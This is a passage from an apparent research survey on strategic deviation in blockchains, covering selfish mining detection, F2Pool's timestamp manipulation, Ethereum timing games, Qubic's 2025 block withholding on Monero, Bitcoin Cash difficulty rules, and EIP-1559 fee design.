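For example, suppose a miner finds 2,000 of 10,000 blocks, or 20 percent. If everyone follows the rules, about 20 percent of those 2,000 blocks are followed by another from the same miner, which gives about 400 consecutive pairs. Chance would rarely move this number by more than about 30 in either direction, so a count of 500 would need another explanation.

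Li, Campajola and Tessone applied the test to Bitcoin, Litecoin, Ethereum, Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash. The signs of abnormal mining were strongest in Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash and weaker in Ethereum. Miners can collect rewards at many addresses, which would hide a run of blocks by one miner, so the researchers also grouped addresses that seemed to belong to the same owner. In Monacoin they found groups of miners who might have been sharing new blocks with one another before publishing them.

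*Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) notes that they acknowledged other possible causes of unusual runs. A miner hears of its own blocks immediately and can start on the next one while others are still waiting. Changes in hash rate can also produce such runs. If the miner in the example had 40 percent of the hash rate during the first 5,000 blocks and then left, its overall share would still be 20 percent, but it would have about 800 consecutive pairs without withholding any blocks. Bitcoin Cash is open to this effect because its miners can switch the same machines to Bitcoin and back when prices change. Testing over short periods reduces the problem but leaves fewer blocks to count.

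Finding no sign of deviation would not prove that nobody was deviating. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* describes a strategy that produces the same pattern of orphan blocks as an honest network with slower connections. In the paper's simplified model, this strategy is profitable for a miner with at least 38.2 percent of the hash rate, whereas ordinary selfish mining needs only a third, even when it never wins a tie. Manipulation is easier to detect in some other systems. *Profitable Manipulations* proves that for one method of choosing leaders in proof-of-stake systems, every profitable manipulation by a participant with less than about 38 percent of the deposits leaves a statistical trace.

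### F2Pool's timestamps

The clearest evidence of a large miner manipulating the protocol comes from Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, which used proof of work until September 2022. Ethereum's miners followed the chain with the greatest total difficulty, and the software adjusted the difficulty at every block according to a timestamp that the miner wrote. Ordinarily, the difficulty rose by 1/2048 if the timestamp was less than 9 seconds after the previous block's, stayed the same if it was between 9 and 17 seconds later, and fell if the gap was longer.

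In 2022, Aviv Yaish, Gilad Stern and Aviv Zohar showed in *Uncle Maker* how a miner could exploit this. Suppose a block has timestamp 100 and a rival has just added another with timestamp 110.

1. The deviator ignores the rival's block and mines its own on top of the earlier one.
2. It finds a block at time 112 but writes 108, which is less than 9 seconds after 100.
3. Its block therefore has a slightly higher difficulty than the rival's, so the other miners switch to it.

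The deviator collects the fees from the transactions in the displaced block, and the rival receives a reduced reward. If another miner extends the rival's block first, the deviator moves to the new end of the chain and loses almost nothing. Unlike a selfish miner, the deviator never has to withhold a block.

Yaish, Stern and Zohar then looked for false timestamps in the blockchain. Most large pools' blocks had an ordinary spread of timestamps, but F2Pool, one of the largest, avoided timestamps at which the difficulty would have dropped. An inaccurate clock would not explain this pattern, because it would have shifted all the timestamps, not only those near a threshold. Chun Wang, a co-founder of F2Pool, responded publicly that the pool respected the consensus rules as they were, and the rules did accept the blocks despite their false timestamps.

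The practice seems to have been more widespread. *Timestamp Manipulation* (2025) examined 111,186 Ethereum blocks from the last few weeks of proof of work, and 100,000 blocks each from Ethereum Classic and EthereumPoW, two related blockchains that still used it. Four large pools showed persistent patterns similar to an attack that combines false timestamps with withheld blocks. It is impossible to tell from the timestamps whether the pools withheld any blocks, because a withheld block looks the same in the chain as one published at once.

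A public label connects one of the pools' addresses, on Ethereum Classic, to F2Pool. Such labels are often the only link between an address and a company, and a pool that wanted to avoid attention could collect its rewards at a new address.

### Publishing late on Ethereum

Ethereum now uses proof of stake and divides time into slots of 12 seconds. The protocol chooses one participant for each slot, who is supposed to publish a block at the start. Other participants vote four seconds into the slot, or earlier if the block has already reached them. A block that arrives shortly before the deadline can therefore still collect most of the votes.

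The proposer gains by waiting because its block becomes more valuable. More users send transactions, and prices on other exchanges move, which creates opportunities for profitable trades. Most proposers leave the choice of transactions to specialists, who bid against one another to fill the block. Their bids tend to rise during the slot, so a proposer can earn more by accepting a later one. Nobody else may propose a block in this slot, so the proposer doesn't risk losing the race to someone else, as a Bitcoin miner who waited would.

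The extra income from publishing late comes largely from the next proposer. If only one proposer publishes two seconds late, its block covers 14 seconds of activity and the following block covers 10. If every proposer publishes two seconds late, each block again covers 12 seconds, so nobody gains, but votes have less time to reach a block before the deadline. *Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) models a related type of blockchain and finds that the timing game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

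*Time is Money* (Caspar Schwarz-Schilling and co-authors, 2023) measured the incentive for proposers to delay their blocks. It found that bids rose with time and that delay was worth the risk, but that participants were not yet exploiting this. Some blocks arrived late, but this is weak evidence that proposers delayed them on purpose, because slow equipment can also hold up requesting a bid, signing it or sending it back.

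Burak Öz and co-authors reached similar conclusions in another 2023 study, *Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate*. The extra income from waiting could exceed the protocol's standard reward for proposing a block. Some late blocks were not orphaned, and some blocks were orphaned even though they came no later than others. Their simulations suggested that the network would keep agreeing on a single chain unless delays became large.

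Staking companies, which run Ethereum software for coin owners, have since experimented openly. Chorus One, for example, published results from deliberately delaying its proposals. A company that competes for customers by advertising higher returns has a reason to disclose this deviation, unlike a selfish miner, who has every reason to hide theirs.

Observers cannot detect timing games from the blockchain alone. Since the change to proof of stake, a block's timestamp is always the start of its slot, so a proposer can no longer falsify it, but the chain does not record when the block was published. Researchers need logs from the services that pass on bids, or computers around the world that record when each block arrives. Different observers receive the same block at different times, and a half-second delay may come from the proposer or from the network.

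*Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) proposes removing the incentive to delay publishing, rather than policing delays, by letting a second participant propose a block in the same slot. A proposer who waits then risks losing to the other. If the two are equally fast, publishing immediately is a Nash equilibrium. If one is slower, the faster one still does best to publish immediately, unless the slower one's block usually reaches the voters only just before the deadline.

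## Two incidents: Monero in 2025 and Bitcoin in 2015

Qubic, a blockchain project that ran a pool mining the currency Monero, declared a "51% takeover" of Monero in August 2025 and later published keys that identified its own blocks. Because of these disclosures, there is an unusually full record of miners withholding blocks on a live network, whereas F2Pool never announced its false timestamps.

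### How Qubic drew miners

Monero is a proof-of-work currency that hides who pays whom. Its chain grows by one block every two minutes on average, and its puzzle suits ordinary computer processors, so miners can easily move between pools. Qubic paid its miners in its own token. It sold the Monero they mined for a dollar-linked coin, used the proceeds to buy Qubic tokens, and destroyed those tokens to support their price.

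Qubic's share of Monero's hash rate rose from under 2 percent in May 2025 to more than a quarter by late July. The Block, in *Qubic's bid for 51% of Monero's hashrate sparks controversy* (2025), put the peak above 27 percent and reported that Qubic planned to stop publishing its hash rate after 2 August. Eyal and Sirer had expected miners to join a selfish pool because withholding blocks would earn them more of the currency they were mining, but Qubic attracted miners with payments in a different currency.

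Around 12 August, Qubic announced that it had reached a majority. Monero's nodes had just dropped six blocks and switched to a longer branch, a process called chain reorganisation. According to The Defiant's *monero faces network reorg community split over qubic role*, analysts at BitMEX Research doubted Qubic's claim and saw no evidence that anyone had spent the same coins twice. Ricardo Spagni, a prominent figure in Monero's community, argued from incentives that a pool with a real majority would keep mining, take all the rewards and drive the others out, which Qubic had not done.

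### Identifying the blocks

Researchers later reconstructed the campaign from their own Monero node, records of Qubic's pool and data that volunteers in the Monero community had collected. Monero hides the recipient of a block's reward, so the chain alone does not show who mined a block. The researchers had three ways around this:

- Qubic's lead developer released a view key after each weekly period, which let anyone check which rewards had gone to Qubic.
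- The volunteers had intercepted messages inside Qubic's own network and matched them to Monero blocks.
- Qubic's blocks had an unusual pattern in a field that pools can fill as they like, so the researchers could recognise them before a key came out.

The pattern matched 13,000 blocks, and 12,989 of them were also on the volunteers' list. That list included another 782 blocks that the pattern missed.

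Qubic's average share of all blocks found, including orphans, was 22.09 percent according to the researchers' main text and 23.38 percent according to their detailed tables, which add the 782 missing blocks. Its share briefly passed 50 percent in some six-hour periods, but each period contains only about 180 blocks, so luck alone can move the share by several percentage points. Its share did not reach 51 percent over any full day or week.

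Timestamps helped show that Qubic was withholding blocks. When a Qubic block competed with another miner's, it usually had an earlier or similar timestamp but tended to reach other nodes later. The researchers checked the timestamps against logs of the jobs that Qubic gave its miners. A new job that built on a Qubic block appeared on average 5.6 seconds after the block's timestamp, which fits mining software that asked for work about every 8 seconds.

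### What withholding earned

The researchers looked for periods of at least four hours with two or more orphan blocks in every hour, and merged those separated by short gaps. They found ten periods of suspected withholding, totaling about 430 hours. Qubic's average share in these periods was 28.02 percent, or 28.33 percent on the fuller count, which suggests that it withheld mostly when its hash rate was high. Orphan branches of several blocks became common during these periods, while at other times they were almost always one block long.

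Withholding blocks hurt Qubic more than it hurt the other miners. On the fuller count, Qubic found 4,345 blocks in the ten periods and lost 1,106 of them, or 25 percent. The other miners lost about 15 percent of theirs.

Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts a result of this kind. Qubic won almost no ties in which another miner found the deciding block, probably because its blocks arrived late, so γ was close to zero and the threshold for profit was about one third. The researchers report that the formula predicts 25.53 percent for a pool with 28.02 percent of the hash rate. With γ = 0, the formula actually gives 24.1 percent, so the predictions below are recalculated with that value of γ. The shares come from the fuller count.

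| Period | Blocks added to the chain | Qubic's hash-rate share | Predicted share of the chain | Actual share of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 508 | 35.3% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 132 | 38.3% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| 3 | 326 | 33.8% | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| 8 | 7,429 | 26.1% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| 9 | 617 | 34.4% | 35.3% | 34.4% |
| 10 | 1,053 | 23.8% | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| All ten | 12,580 | 28.3% | 24.6% | 25.7% |

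Qubic earned more than its hash-rate share only in periods 1 and 3, when it had more than a third of the hash rate. It gained about 14 and 7 blocks, so luck could explain both gains. It broke even in period 9, and in the four periods not shown it earned 0.4 to 3 percentage points less than its share. In period 8, by far the longest, Qubic withheld blocks with only about a quarter of the hash rate, a level at which the formula predicts a clear loss.

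Qubic did far worse in the second period than the formula predicts. It lost all 14 races it entered and split its own branch six times in about 95 minutes, which suggests faulty software. The formula assumes that the pool carries out its strategy perfectly.

Qubic also varied its strategy. In the early periods it mostly released its blocks when its lead had shrunk to one, as Eyal and Sirer's pool does. In period 8 it often released them while still two ahead, which avoids ties but orphans fewer rival blocks. The researchers modelled such a cautious strategy. Their derivation implies that a pool with 28.02 percent of the hash rate would get about 23.3 percent of the chain, although they report 17.82 percent. By either figure, this strategy earns less than both selfish mining and following the rules.

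The researchers tried 80 combinations of thresholds for choosing the periods, and in every one Qubic earned fewer blocks than its hash rate would have brought at Monero's normal pace.

### Switching the strategy on and off

These figures leave out a possible delayed gain. Once withholding has lowered the difficulty, a pool that returns to ordinary mining can find blocks with less work. Kevin Alarcón Negy, Peter Rizun and Emin Gün Sirer examined this strategy, called intermittent selfish mining, in 2020.

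Under some difficulty adjustment rules, withholding blocks can be profitable for a pool below the usual threshold. Suppose each day's difficulty depends on how fast the chain grew the day before, and a pool with 32 percent of the hash rate withholds blocks every other day, with γ = 0. The figures are per 100 blocks that the chain would normally add in a day.

| | Withholding day | Ordinary day | Average |
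|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 100% | 77% | |
| Blocks added to the chain | 77.4 | 129.1 | 103.3 |
| Blocks the pool earns | 23.9 | 41.3 | 32.6 |

The pool averages 32.6 blocks a day instead of 32. If it withheld every day, the difficulty would stay low and the pool would earn 30.8. The extra 0.6 blocks come from the chain growing faster, and the other miners earn more blocks too. This comes at the expense of the currency's holders, because new coins appear ahead of schedule.

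Bitcoin's rules remove this advantage. Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty every 2,016 blocks, so the easy stretch ends sooner than the slow one. If the same pool alternated between such stretches, it would earn only 30.4 blocks in the time it would take to earn 32 by following the rules. It would need more than 36 percent of the hash rate to gain from alternating.

Monero adjusts its difficulty at every block, based on roughly the last day's blocks, so a pool there waits less time for the puzzle to get easier. To see whether Qubic benefited, the researchers estimated what the difficulty would have been if the chain had kept its normal pace during the ten periods. In the gaps after those periods, Qubic earned 7,806 blocks, about 462 more than it would have at the higher estimated difficulty.

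Even so, Qubic earned 4 percent less than a miner with the same hash rate would have earned by following the rules while the chain grew at its normal pace. Over the periods and the gaps together, it earned 11,045 blocks rather than 11,505. With Monero's fixed reward of 0.6 coins per block, the shortfall was worth between $65,000 and $95,000 at that season's prices.

### Whether Qubic wanted the rewards

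Since Qubic lost Monero by withholding blocks, it may have had another aim. Kroll, Davey and Felten argued in 2013 that following Bitcoin's rules was an equilibrium, but they also described a "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker profits from damaging confidence in a currency. Qubic publicised the campaign heavily, and its miners' income depended on the price of its own token.

Prices do not show that such a plan worked. Between 1 August and 17 October 2025, Monero's price fell 1 percent and the price of Qubic's token fell 43 percent. Qubic may still have wanted the attention, or it may have tried to earn more Monero and done it badly. The block records fit both explanations. They show that a pool with about a quarter of the hash rate can disrupt a network for weeks, but one campaign by a pool with unusual incentives is weak evidence of how often miners withhold blocks.

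### How Monero's community responded

The volunteers first tried to expose Qubic's secret blocks. Qubic sent jobs to its miners over an open network, and each job contained a draft block. When a miner reported a solution, the volunteers could match it to the draft, rebuild the finished block and send it to Monero's nodes before Qubic did. This would remove the head start Qubic gained by keeping the block secret.

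Qubic responded by encrypting the solution messages, at first with a simple method that the volunteers broke. It then changed its methods and keys several times. Finally, it left the transactions out of the drafts, so nobody could rebuild a block until Qubic had published it. The researchers could not establish whether the volunteers' efforts changed any race, because the volunteers acted outside Monero's protocol.

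The other proposals would have changed what honest miners do. In detective mining, which Spagni proposed in August 2025, ordinary pools watch a selfish pool's jobs to learn the identifier of its newest secret block, then mine on top of it, so they no longer waste work on a branch that is about to lose. According to Bitcoinist's *Monero Eyes ‘Detective Mining’ Defense After Qubic Attack*, this requires new pool software but no change to Monero's consensus rules. The big pools would have to adopt it, and they would be deliberately extending the attacker's chain.

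A developer known as tevador proposed adapting a scheme called Publish or Perish, in which miners comparing two branches ignore blocks that arrive well after competing ones, so a withheld block loses its value. The proposal had two versions, one that needs only the support of most honest miners and a more thorough one that changes the consensus rules. Neither helps against a pool with more than half the hash rate. Both also rely on miners judging whether a block is late, and a slow connection can make an honest block look withheld.

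The pressure grew in September 2025, when a reorganisation removed 18 blocks and cancelled more than 100 transactions. Recipients of Monero normally wait ten blocks before treating a payment as safe, so the reorganisation exceeded the usual margin. Protos' *Qubic voids over 100 Monero transactions with longest ever ‘reorg’* blamed Qubic. The Japanese exchange bitbank, in *Monero上で18ブロックの再編成が発生 約117件の取引が無効化*, called the cause unknown and reported that Qubic's founder, Sergey Ivancheglo, denied involvement.

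Monero's developers then considered an emergency measure that had been in the code since 2014. Trusted operators would publish the identifier of a recent block through the domain name system, and nodes would refuse any branch that contradicted it. *Monero community input needed*, a call for comments, acknowledged that Monero would be less decentralised while the measure was in force. A selfish pool could still win short races, but it could not undo payments many blocks deep.

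None of these proposals appears to have become part of Monero's rules by December 2026. In *Monero 0.18.4.3 'Fluorine Fermi' released*, the maintainer selsta (2025) lists better protection against spying nodes among the highlights of the October 2025 release, but no change to how nodes choose between branches. The next large upgrade, FCMP++, concerns privacy and still had no activation date in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures*.

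### Building on a block nobody had checked

A detective miner has to extend a block without seeing its transactions. Bitcoin's largest pools were already doing something similar in 2015 to save time.

Each Bitcoin block has a short header, which contains a version number, the previous block's identifier and the puzzle's solution. The header can reach a miner before the rest of the block does. Under the protocol, a miner should wait for the whole block and check it before building on it. In a mailing-list thread that Raystonn (2015) opened as *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations*, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd explained why miners are tempted not to wait. The delay lasts between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which matters when profit margins are low.

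If a miner waited 10 seconds for each block, it would lose 10 of every 600 seconds of mining, or 1.7 percent of its income. A miner whose profit is 5 percent of its income could raise that profit by a third by skipping the wait. It would have to leave its own next block empty, because the unseen block may already contain the same transactions. An empty block earns no fees, but fees were a small part of the reward at the time.

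In 2015, Loi Luu and co-authors called the wider problem the verifier's dilemma. Checking a block takes time that a miner could spend on the puzzle, and the protocol pays nothing for it, though everybody who relies on the chain benefits. As long as the others check, invalid blocks are rare and skipping the check is nearly always safe. But if most miners skip it, the longest chain can end up building on an invalid block. Luu and co-authors focused on the computing work of checking complicated transactions, whereas the pools in 2015 skipped checks mainly to avoid waiting for the block to arrive.

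BIP66, a rule that tightened the format of digital signatures, took effect on 4 July 2015, once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks had the new version number. Updated software then rejected blocks with the old number. BTC Nuggets, a small pool that had not updated, mined a block with the old number. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, F2Pool added two blocks to it, AntPool added one and F2Pool added two more, all of them empty. The invalid branch grew to six blocks between 02:10 and 03:50 before the valid chain overtook it. A second invalid branch began the next evening and reached three blocks.

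About half the network's hash rate was mining without full checks, although those pools had signalled that they would enforce the new rule. They could also have avoided the mistake without losing any time. In the same thread, Tier Nolan pointed out that the header contained the version number, which was enough to reject the block. Nolan also suggested that miners build on an unchecked header only if the block before it had passed a full check. Miners could then still save nearly as much time, and an invalid branch would stop after a block or two.

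The nine orphaned blocks would have earned 25 bitcoins each, a total of 225, worth more than $50,000. No double spending occurred during the first split, but people whose wallets relied on others to check the chain were at risk because they could see payments confirmed on a branch that was about to disappear. Bitcoin's website told them to wait for 30 more blocks than usual, about five hours.

A week later, Nathan Wilcox argued on the developers' mailing list that miners' disincentive to verify weakened the network. Garzik (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, replied that the miners responsible had already been punished with lost income. But if mining without waiting to check blocks saved 10 seconds a block, miners with half the hash rate would have gained about 30 bitcoins a day, so the 225 they lost was little more than a week's extra income. At that rate, the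 practice would lose money only if accidents of this size happened about once a week or more.

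## Before and after a change of rules: Bitcoin Cash and Ethereum

Unlike Monero, which kept its rules after the events of 2025, Bitcoin Cash and Ethereum have changed theirs, so we can compare their participants' behaviour under two sets of incentives.

### A rule that paid miners to leave

Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in August 2017 in a dispute over block size. The new chain kept Bitcoin's puzzle, so miners could move between the two. It also inherited Bitcoin's difficulty, which under Bitcoin's rule could not fall until the chain had found 2,016 blocks. With 5 percent of Bitcoin's computing power, that would have taken 40 weeks instead of two.

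The developers therefore added the emergency rule in Bitcoin Cash Node's *UAHF Technical Specification* (2017). If six blocks took 12 hours or more, the difficulty fell by 20 percent, and it could fall again at the next block. No matching rule raised the difficulty when blocks came too fast, so increases had to wait for the ordinary recalculation every 2,016 blocks.

A miner's expected income from a coin is proportional to the coin's price divided by its difficulty. Suppose a recalculation has just set Bitcoin Cash's difficulty at 100, and at that difficulty mining it pays half as much as mining Bitcoin. Loyal miners, who stay regardless, then find a block every two hours on average. Other miners choose whichever coin pays more, and when they join Bitcoin Cash, its total computing power is 15 times that of the loyal miners alone. Both coins' prices and Bitcoin's difficulty stay constant.

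| Blocks since the recalculation | Difficulty | Pay compared with Bitcoin | Who mines | Average time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | 100 | 0.50 | Loyal miners | 120 minutes |
| 12–14 | 80, 64, 51 | 0.63, 0.78, 0.98 | Loyal miners | 96, 77, 61 minutes |
| 15–16 | 41, 33 | 1.22, 1.53 | Everyone | About 3 minutes |
| 17–2,016 | 26 | 1.91 | Everyone | 2.1 minutes |
| Next recalculation | 92 | 0.54 | Loyal miners | 110 minutes |

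The difficulty keeps falling after the switching miners return because the rule compares medians of the last 11 timestamps, which lag by about five blocks. The 2,016 blocks between recalculations take four days instead of 14, so the recalculation multiplies the difficulty by 3.5 and the switching miners leave again.

Over the four days, a switching miner earns 66 percent more per unit of computing power than one who stays with Bitcoin, and 8 percent more than one who stays with Bitcoin Cash. Most of the gain comes from coins issued ahead of schedule, as in intermittent selfish mining. BitMEX Research's *The Litecoin vs. Dogecoin hash-rate wars of 2014* makes the same point about 2017. A Bitcoin Cash block was always worth less than a Bitcoin block, so mining it paid more only while its blocks came faster. Switching broke no rules, because both protocols let miners come and go.

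### What miners did in 2017

In *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019) traced these movements in the records of both chains and two mining pools, and called the behaviour fickle mining. Bitcoin Cash produced 2,016 blocks in about three days when the switching miners were present, but a single block sometimes took about four hours when they were absent. Between 2 and 4 October, only five miners remained, and two accounts produced about 70 percent of the blocks. An attacker with 1 or 2 percent of the two coins' combined computing power could have reversed payments during that time.

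Kwon and colleagues also modelled the choice as a game in which each miner works on Bitcoin, works on Bitcoin Cash or switches between them. If all miners are small and Bitcoin Cash has few committed supporters, the game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody switches and Bitcoin Cash has a share k/(k + 1) of the computing power, where k is its price relative to Bitcoin's. At a tenth of Bitcoin's price, that is about 9 percent. In the other, only the committed supporters keep mining Bitcoin Cash after its difficulty rises. The records suggest that Bitcoin Cash was often close to the second kind until 13 November 2017, when it replaced the emergency rule.

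### The replacement and its daily bursts

Under the new rule, set out in Bitcoin Cash Node's *November 13th Bitcoin Cash Hardfork Technical Details* (2017), the difficulty changed at every block. The software added up the work in roughly the last 144 blocks, a day's worth, and divided it by the time they had taken. If those blocks took 18 hours instead of 24, the next difficulty was a third higher than their average.

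After the upgrade, cycles lasting several days disappeared, and Kwon and colleagues found the two coins close to stable coexistence. In the second week of November, Bitcoin Cash also rose briefly to about 0.4 of Bitcoin's price, which in their model draws miners towards coexistence. But the mining pattern then stayed much the same until December 2018, so the brief rise is unlikely to explain it. The upgrade also included two changes to signature rules, which have no obvious connection to miners' choice of coin.

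The new rule did not remove the bad equilibrium. Kwon and colleagues proved that the same equilibria exist when the difficulty adjusts at every block. They suggested that switching had become more of a nuisance because miners had to do it faster, and warned that switching could return if miners automated it.

Some switching continued. Ilie, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Unstable Throughput*, found that Bitcoin Cash still averaged one block every ten minutes over a day, but had many more hours than Bitcoin with either a great many blocks or none. Busy hours tended to recur 24 hours later. They traced this echo to the 144-block window, where a block leaving the window affects the difficulty as much as a new one:

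1. Switching miners arrive and find 30 blocks at two-minute intervals.
2. The difficulty rises and they leave.
3. A day later, those 30 quick blocks drop out of the window, and 30 blocks at the normal ten-minute spacing take their place. The window now covers 28 hours instead of 24, so the difficulty falls by about 14 percent.
4. Mining pays about 17 percent more, the switching miners return, and the next burst begins.

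Bitcoin's rule also relies on past blocks, but Bitcoin Cash had only about 3 percent of Bitcoin's computing power, so the same group of miners joining or leaving changed its block times far more. Block times varied widely after Bitcoin Cash's reward halved in April 2020. K33's *The aftermath of the BCH and BSV halvings* describes two or three blocks an hour for most of the day and peaks of 30 an hour during a seven-hour window.

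Bitcoin is an imperfect control for these comparisons, because miners who join one chain leave the other. BitMEX Research's *The Bitcoin Cash Difficulty Adjustment Mechanism* (2017) gives an example in which the price of Bitcoin Cash doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 bitcoins. All miners move to Bitcoin Cash at once, and its blocks take 1.7 minutes. Within a day, its difficulty adjusts and two thirds of the computing power returns to Bitcoin, but Bitcoin's blocks take 12.5 minutes until Bitcoin's difficulty also adjusts, which can take up to two weeks.

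### Theory and the rule of 2020

Noda, Okumura and Hashimoto (2020) judged the 2017 rule more favourably in *An Economic Analysis of Difficulty Adjustment Algorithms in Proof-of-Work Blockchain Systems*. In their model, miners switch off machines that earn less than their electricity costs. The stability of Bitcoin's rule depends on the elasticity, the percentage by which computing power rises when the reward rises by 1 percent. The rule sets the next difficulty as if the elasticity were zero, so it overshoots. If the puzzle is 10 percent too easy and the elasticity is 0.5, the next puzzle is roughly 5 percent too hard, the one after that is 2.5 percent too easy, and the error shrinks towards zero. With an elasticity of 2, the error grows to about 20 and then 40 percent.

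According to Kawaguchi and Noda, in *Miners’ Reward elasticity and Stability of Competing Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, Bitcoin's rule brings a single currency back to its target pace only if the elasticity is below 1. The limit is 144 for Bitcoin Cash's 2017 rule and 575 for the rule that replaced it in 2020. Using the 2020 halvings, on 8 April for Bitcoin Cash and 11 May for Bitcoin, they estimated an elasticity of 5.4 for Bitcoin Cash and 0.6 for Bitcoin. By these estimates, Bitcoin's rule works because its miners respond weakly to changes in reward, and Bitcoin Cash could not have kept the same rule.

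An elasticity of 5.4, far below 144, is compatible with the daily bursts that occurred. A system that is stable in this sense returns towards its target after a disturbance, but it may return slowly, and chance disturbs it at every block. Some miners also respond abruptly to changes in pay. Ilie and colleagues simulated a group with four times the chain's base computing power that arrives as soon as pay rises 5 percent, and no single elasticity describes such a group.

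The third rule, ASERT, took effect in November 2020 and has no window. freetrader, Toomim and colleagues (2020), in *2020-NOV-15 ASERT Difficulty Adjustment Algorithm (aserti3-2d)*, tied the difficulty to a fixed schedule:

difficulty = starting difficulty × 2^((600n − t)/172,800),

where n is the number of blocks found since the starting point and t the number of seconds that have passed. A chain that is two days ahead of schedule has twice its starting difficulty, and one that is six hours ahead has a difficulty 9 percent higher. It makes no difference when the blocks arrived, so a burst leaves no echo the next day. Ilie and colleagues had derived an essentially equivalent rule, and in their simulation of 100,000 blocks it removed the daily pattern.

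Field evidence is thinner. In *ASERT*, a developers' forum thread with data up to February 2021, one contributor's charts showed that the difficulty had become modestly steadier. Users still complained of blocks that took an hour, but this proves little, because even with perfectly steady mining, about one block in 400, or one every three days, takes over an hour by chance.

Bitcoin Cash also split again on the day of the change. The dispute was over a proposed 8 percent charge on mining, according to CF Benchmarks' *Bitcoin Cash eyes soft landing after hard fork*, so some miners may have left for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The daily echo would be the best test of the new rule, because a 144-block window should produce an echo at 24 hours, while a change in price or membership should not.

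The journal version of the economic analysis (Noda, Okumura and Hashimoto, 2025) adds a reason why a flawed rule may survive. Miners with high costs profit from Bitcoin's instability because they can mine only when the puzzle is easy, so they may oppose a change that would help users.

### Bidding for space on Ethereum

Ethereum measures the work a transaction requires in units called gas, and limits the gas in each block. Until August 2021, it allocated this gas by first-price auction. Users bid a price per unit, usually stated in gwei (billionths of a coin), miners took the highest bids, and each user paid what they had bid.

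Suppose a block has room for two transactions of equal size, and three users would pay up to 100, 60 and 40 gwei. If each bids their maximum, the first pays 100 but could have won with 41, so bidding one's true value is not an equilibrium. If the users knew each other's values, the first two would bid just above 40. In practice, users had to guess, so some overpaid and others waited.

EIP-1559, a change that took effect on 5 August 2021, replaced most of the guessing with a posted price. Every transaction pays a base fee per unit of gas, which the protocol destroys, and the user may add a tip for the miner. The user sets a maximum total and the maximum tip. After each block, the base fee b changes according to how much gas g the block used compared with a target T:

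new b = b × [1 + (1/8) × (g − T)/T].

The target was initially 15 million units of gas per block, and the limit was 30 million. A full block raises the base fee by 12.5 percent, and an empty block lowers it by the same percentage. If the base fee is 40 gwei and a block uses 24 million units, the next base fee is 40 × [1 + (1/8) × 0.6] = 43 gwei. A user who sets a maximum fee of 50 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei then pays 45 gwei per unit of gas, of which the protocol burns 43.

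### What the new auction guarantees

Tim Roughgarden analysed the proposal in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) and tested it against three kinds of deviation:

- **Users.** A user does best by stating their true maximum and a tip that just covers the miner's cost of including the transaction, whatever others bid. This fails when the base fee is so low that more transactions qualify than fit in the block. Users then compete through tips, which is a first-price auction again.
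- **Miners.** A miner gains nothing by adding fake transactions or leaving out worthwhile ones. This holds only for a miner who cares about the current block alone. A large miner who looked further ahead might leave blocks partly empty to push the base fee down and collect higher tips later.
- **Side deals.** A miner and its users cannot do better by arranging payments outside the protocol. This is why the protocol destroys the base fee. If miners received it, one could accept 43 gwei from a user willing to pay only 30 and secretly return 20, and the posted price would mean nothing.

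Hao Chung and Elaine Shi showed in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) that when block space is limited, no useful fee mechanism, even a randomized one, can both make truthful bidding always best and rule out profitable deals between the miner and a single user. With unlimited block space, a mechanism can do both, but only if the miner earns nothing from fees.

Suppose the base fee is 10, one place is left in the block, and two users would pay at most 12 and 20 in total. If the miner chooses by tip, the second user wins by tipping slightly more than 2, so they have no reason to tip the full 10 they could. If the rules ban tips and pick a winner at random, that user gains by paying the miner privately.

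### Fees before and after August 2021

*Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559* (2022), by Yulin Liu and colleagues, used records of blocks, pending transactions and exchange prices to measure the effects of the change. Users found it easier to choose a fee, paid more similar prices within a block and waited less. The general level of fees and the security of the chain changed little. The study also found that larger blocks led to more competing blocks, and that users waited longer when the price of Ethereum's coin was volatile.

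These results fit the theory, which predicts simpler bidding but not lower fees. But EIP-1559 also let blocks grow to twice their target size, so users may have waited less partly because blocks had room for sudden increases in demand. The same upgrade reduced gas refunds and postponed a scheduled increase in mining difficulty that would have slowed the chain. Demand also rose that month, during a boom in digital collectibles.

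Users could keep sending transactions in the old format, so wallets moved to the new one at different speeds. Researchers can therefore compare users who had switched with those who had not, as well as periods before and after the change, though people who updated early may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### A base fee that swings

Like a difficulty rule, the base fee responds to the last block while users respond to the fee. Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) that the fee settles if each adjustment is small enough. With larger adjustments, it can oscillate or even behave chaotically.

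The risk is greatest when users value space about equally. Suppose there are always enough users to fill a block, each willing to pay up to 42 gwei, and ignore tips. At a base fee of 40 the block is full, so the fee rises to 45. Nobody pays that, so the next block is empty and the fee falls to 39.4. The following block is full again. Blocks keep alternating between full and empty, with an occasional extra full one, although demand never changes.

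In a later paper, *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (2022), Leonardos and colleagues proved that, despite these swings, the average block stays between the target and about 6 percent above it. The measured excess on Ethereum was 2.9 percent under proof of work and 2 percent under proof of stake. The swings therefore waste little capacity, and their main effect is to cause delays and unpredictability for users.

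### Separating proposers from builders

Ethereum's next large change concerns the specialists, known as builders, who bid to fill proposers' blocks. They deal with proposers through relays, intermediaries outside the protocol that both sides have to trust. EIP-7732 would bring the bidding into the protocol:

1. The proposer accepts a builder's bid and publishes a commitment to the block's contents at the start of the slot.
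2. The builder reveals the contents later in the slot.
3. A committee of participants votes on whether they arrived in time.

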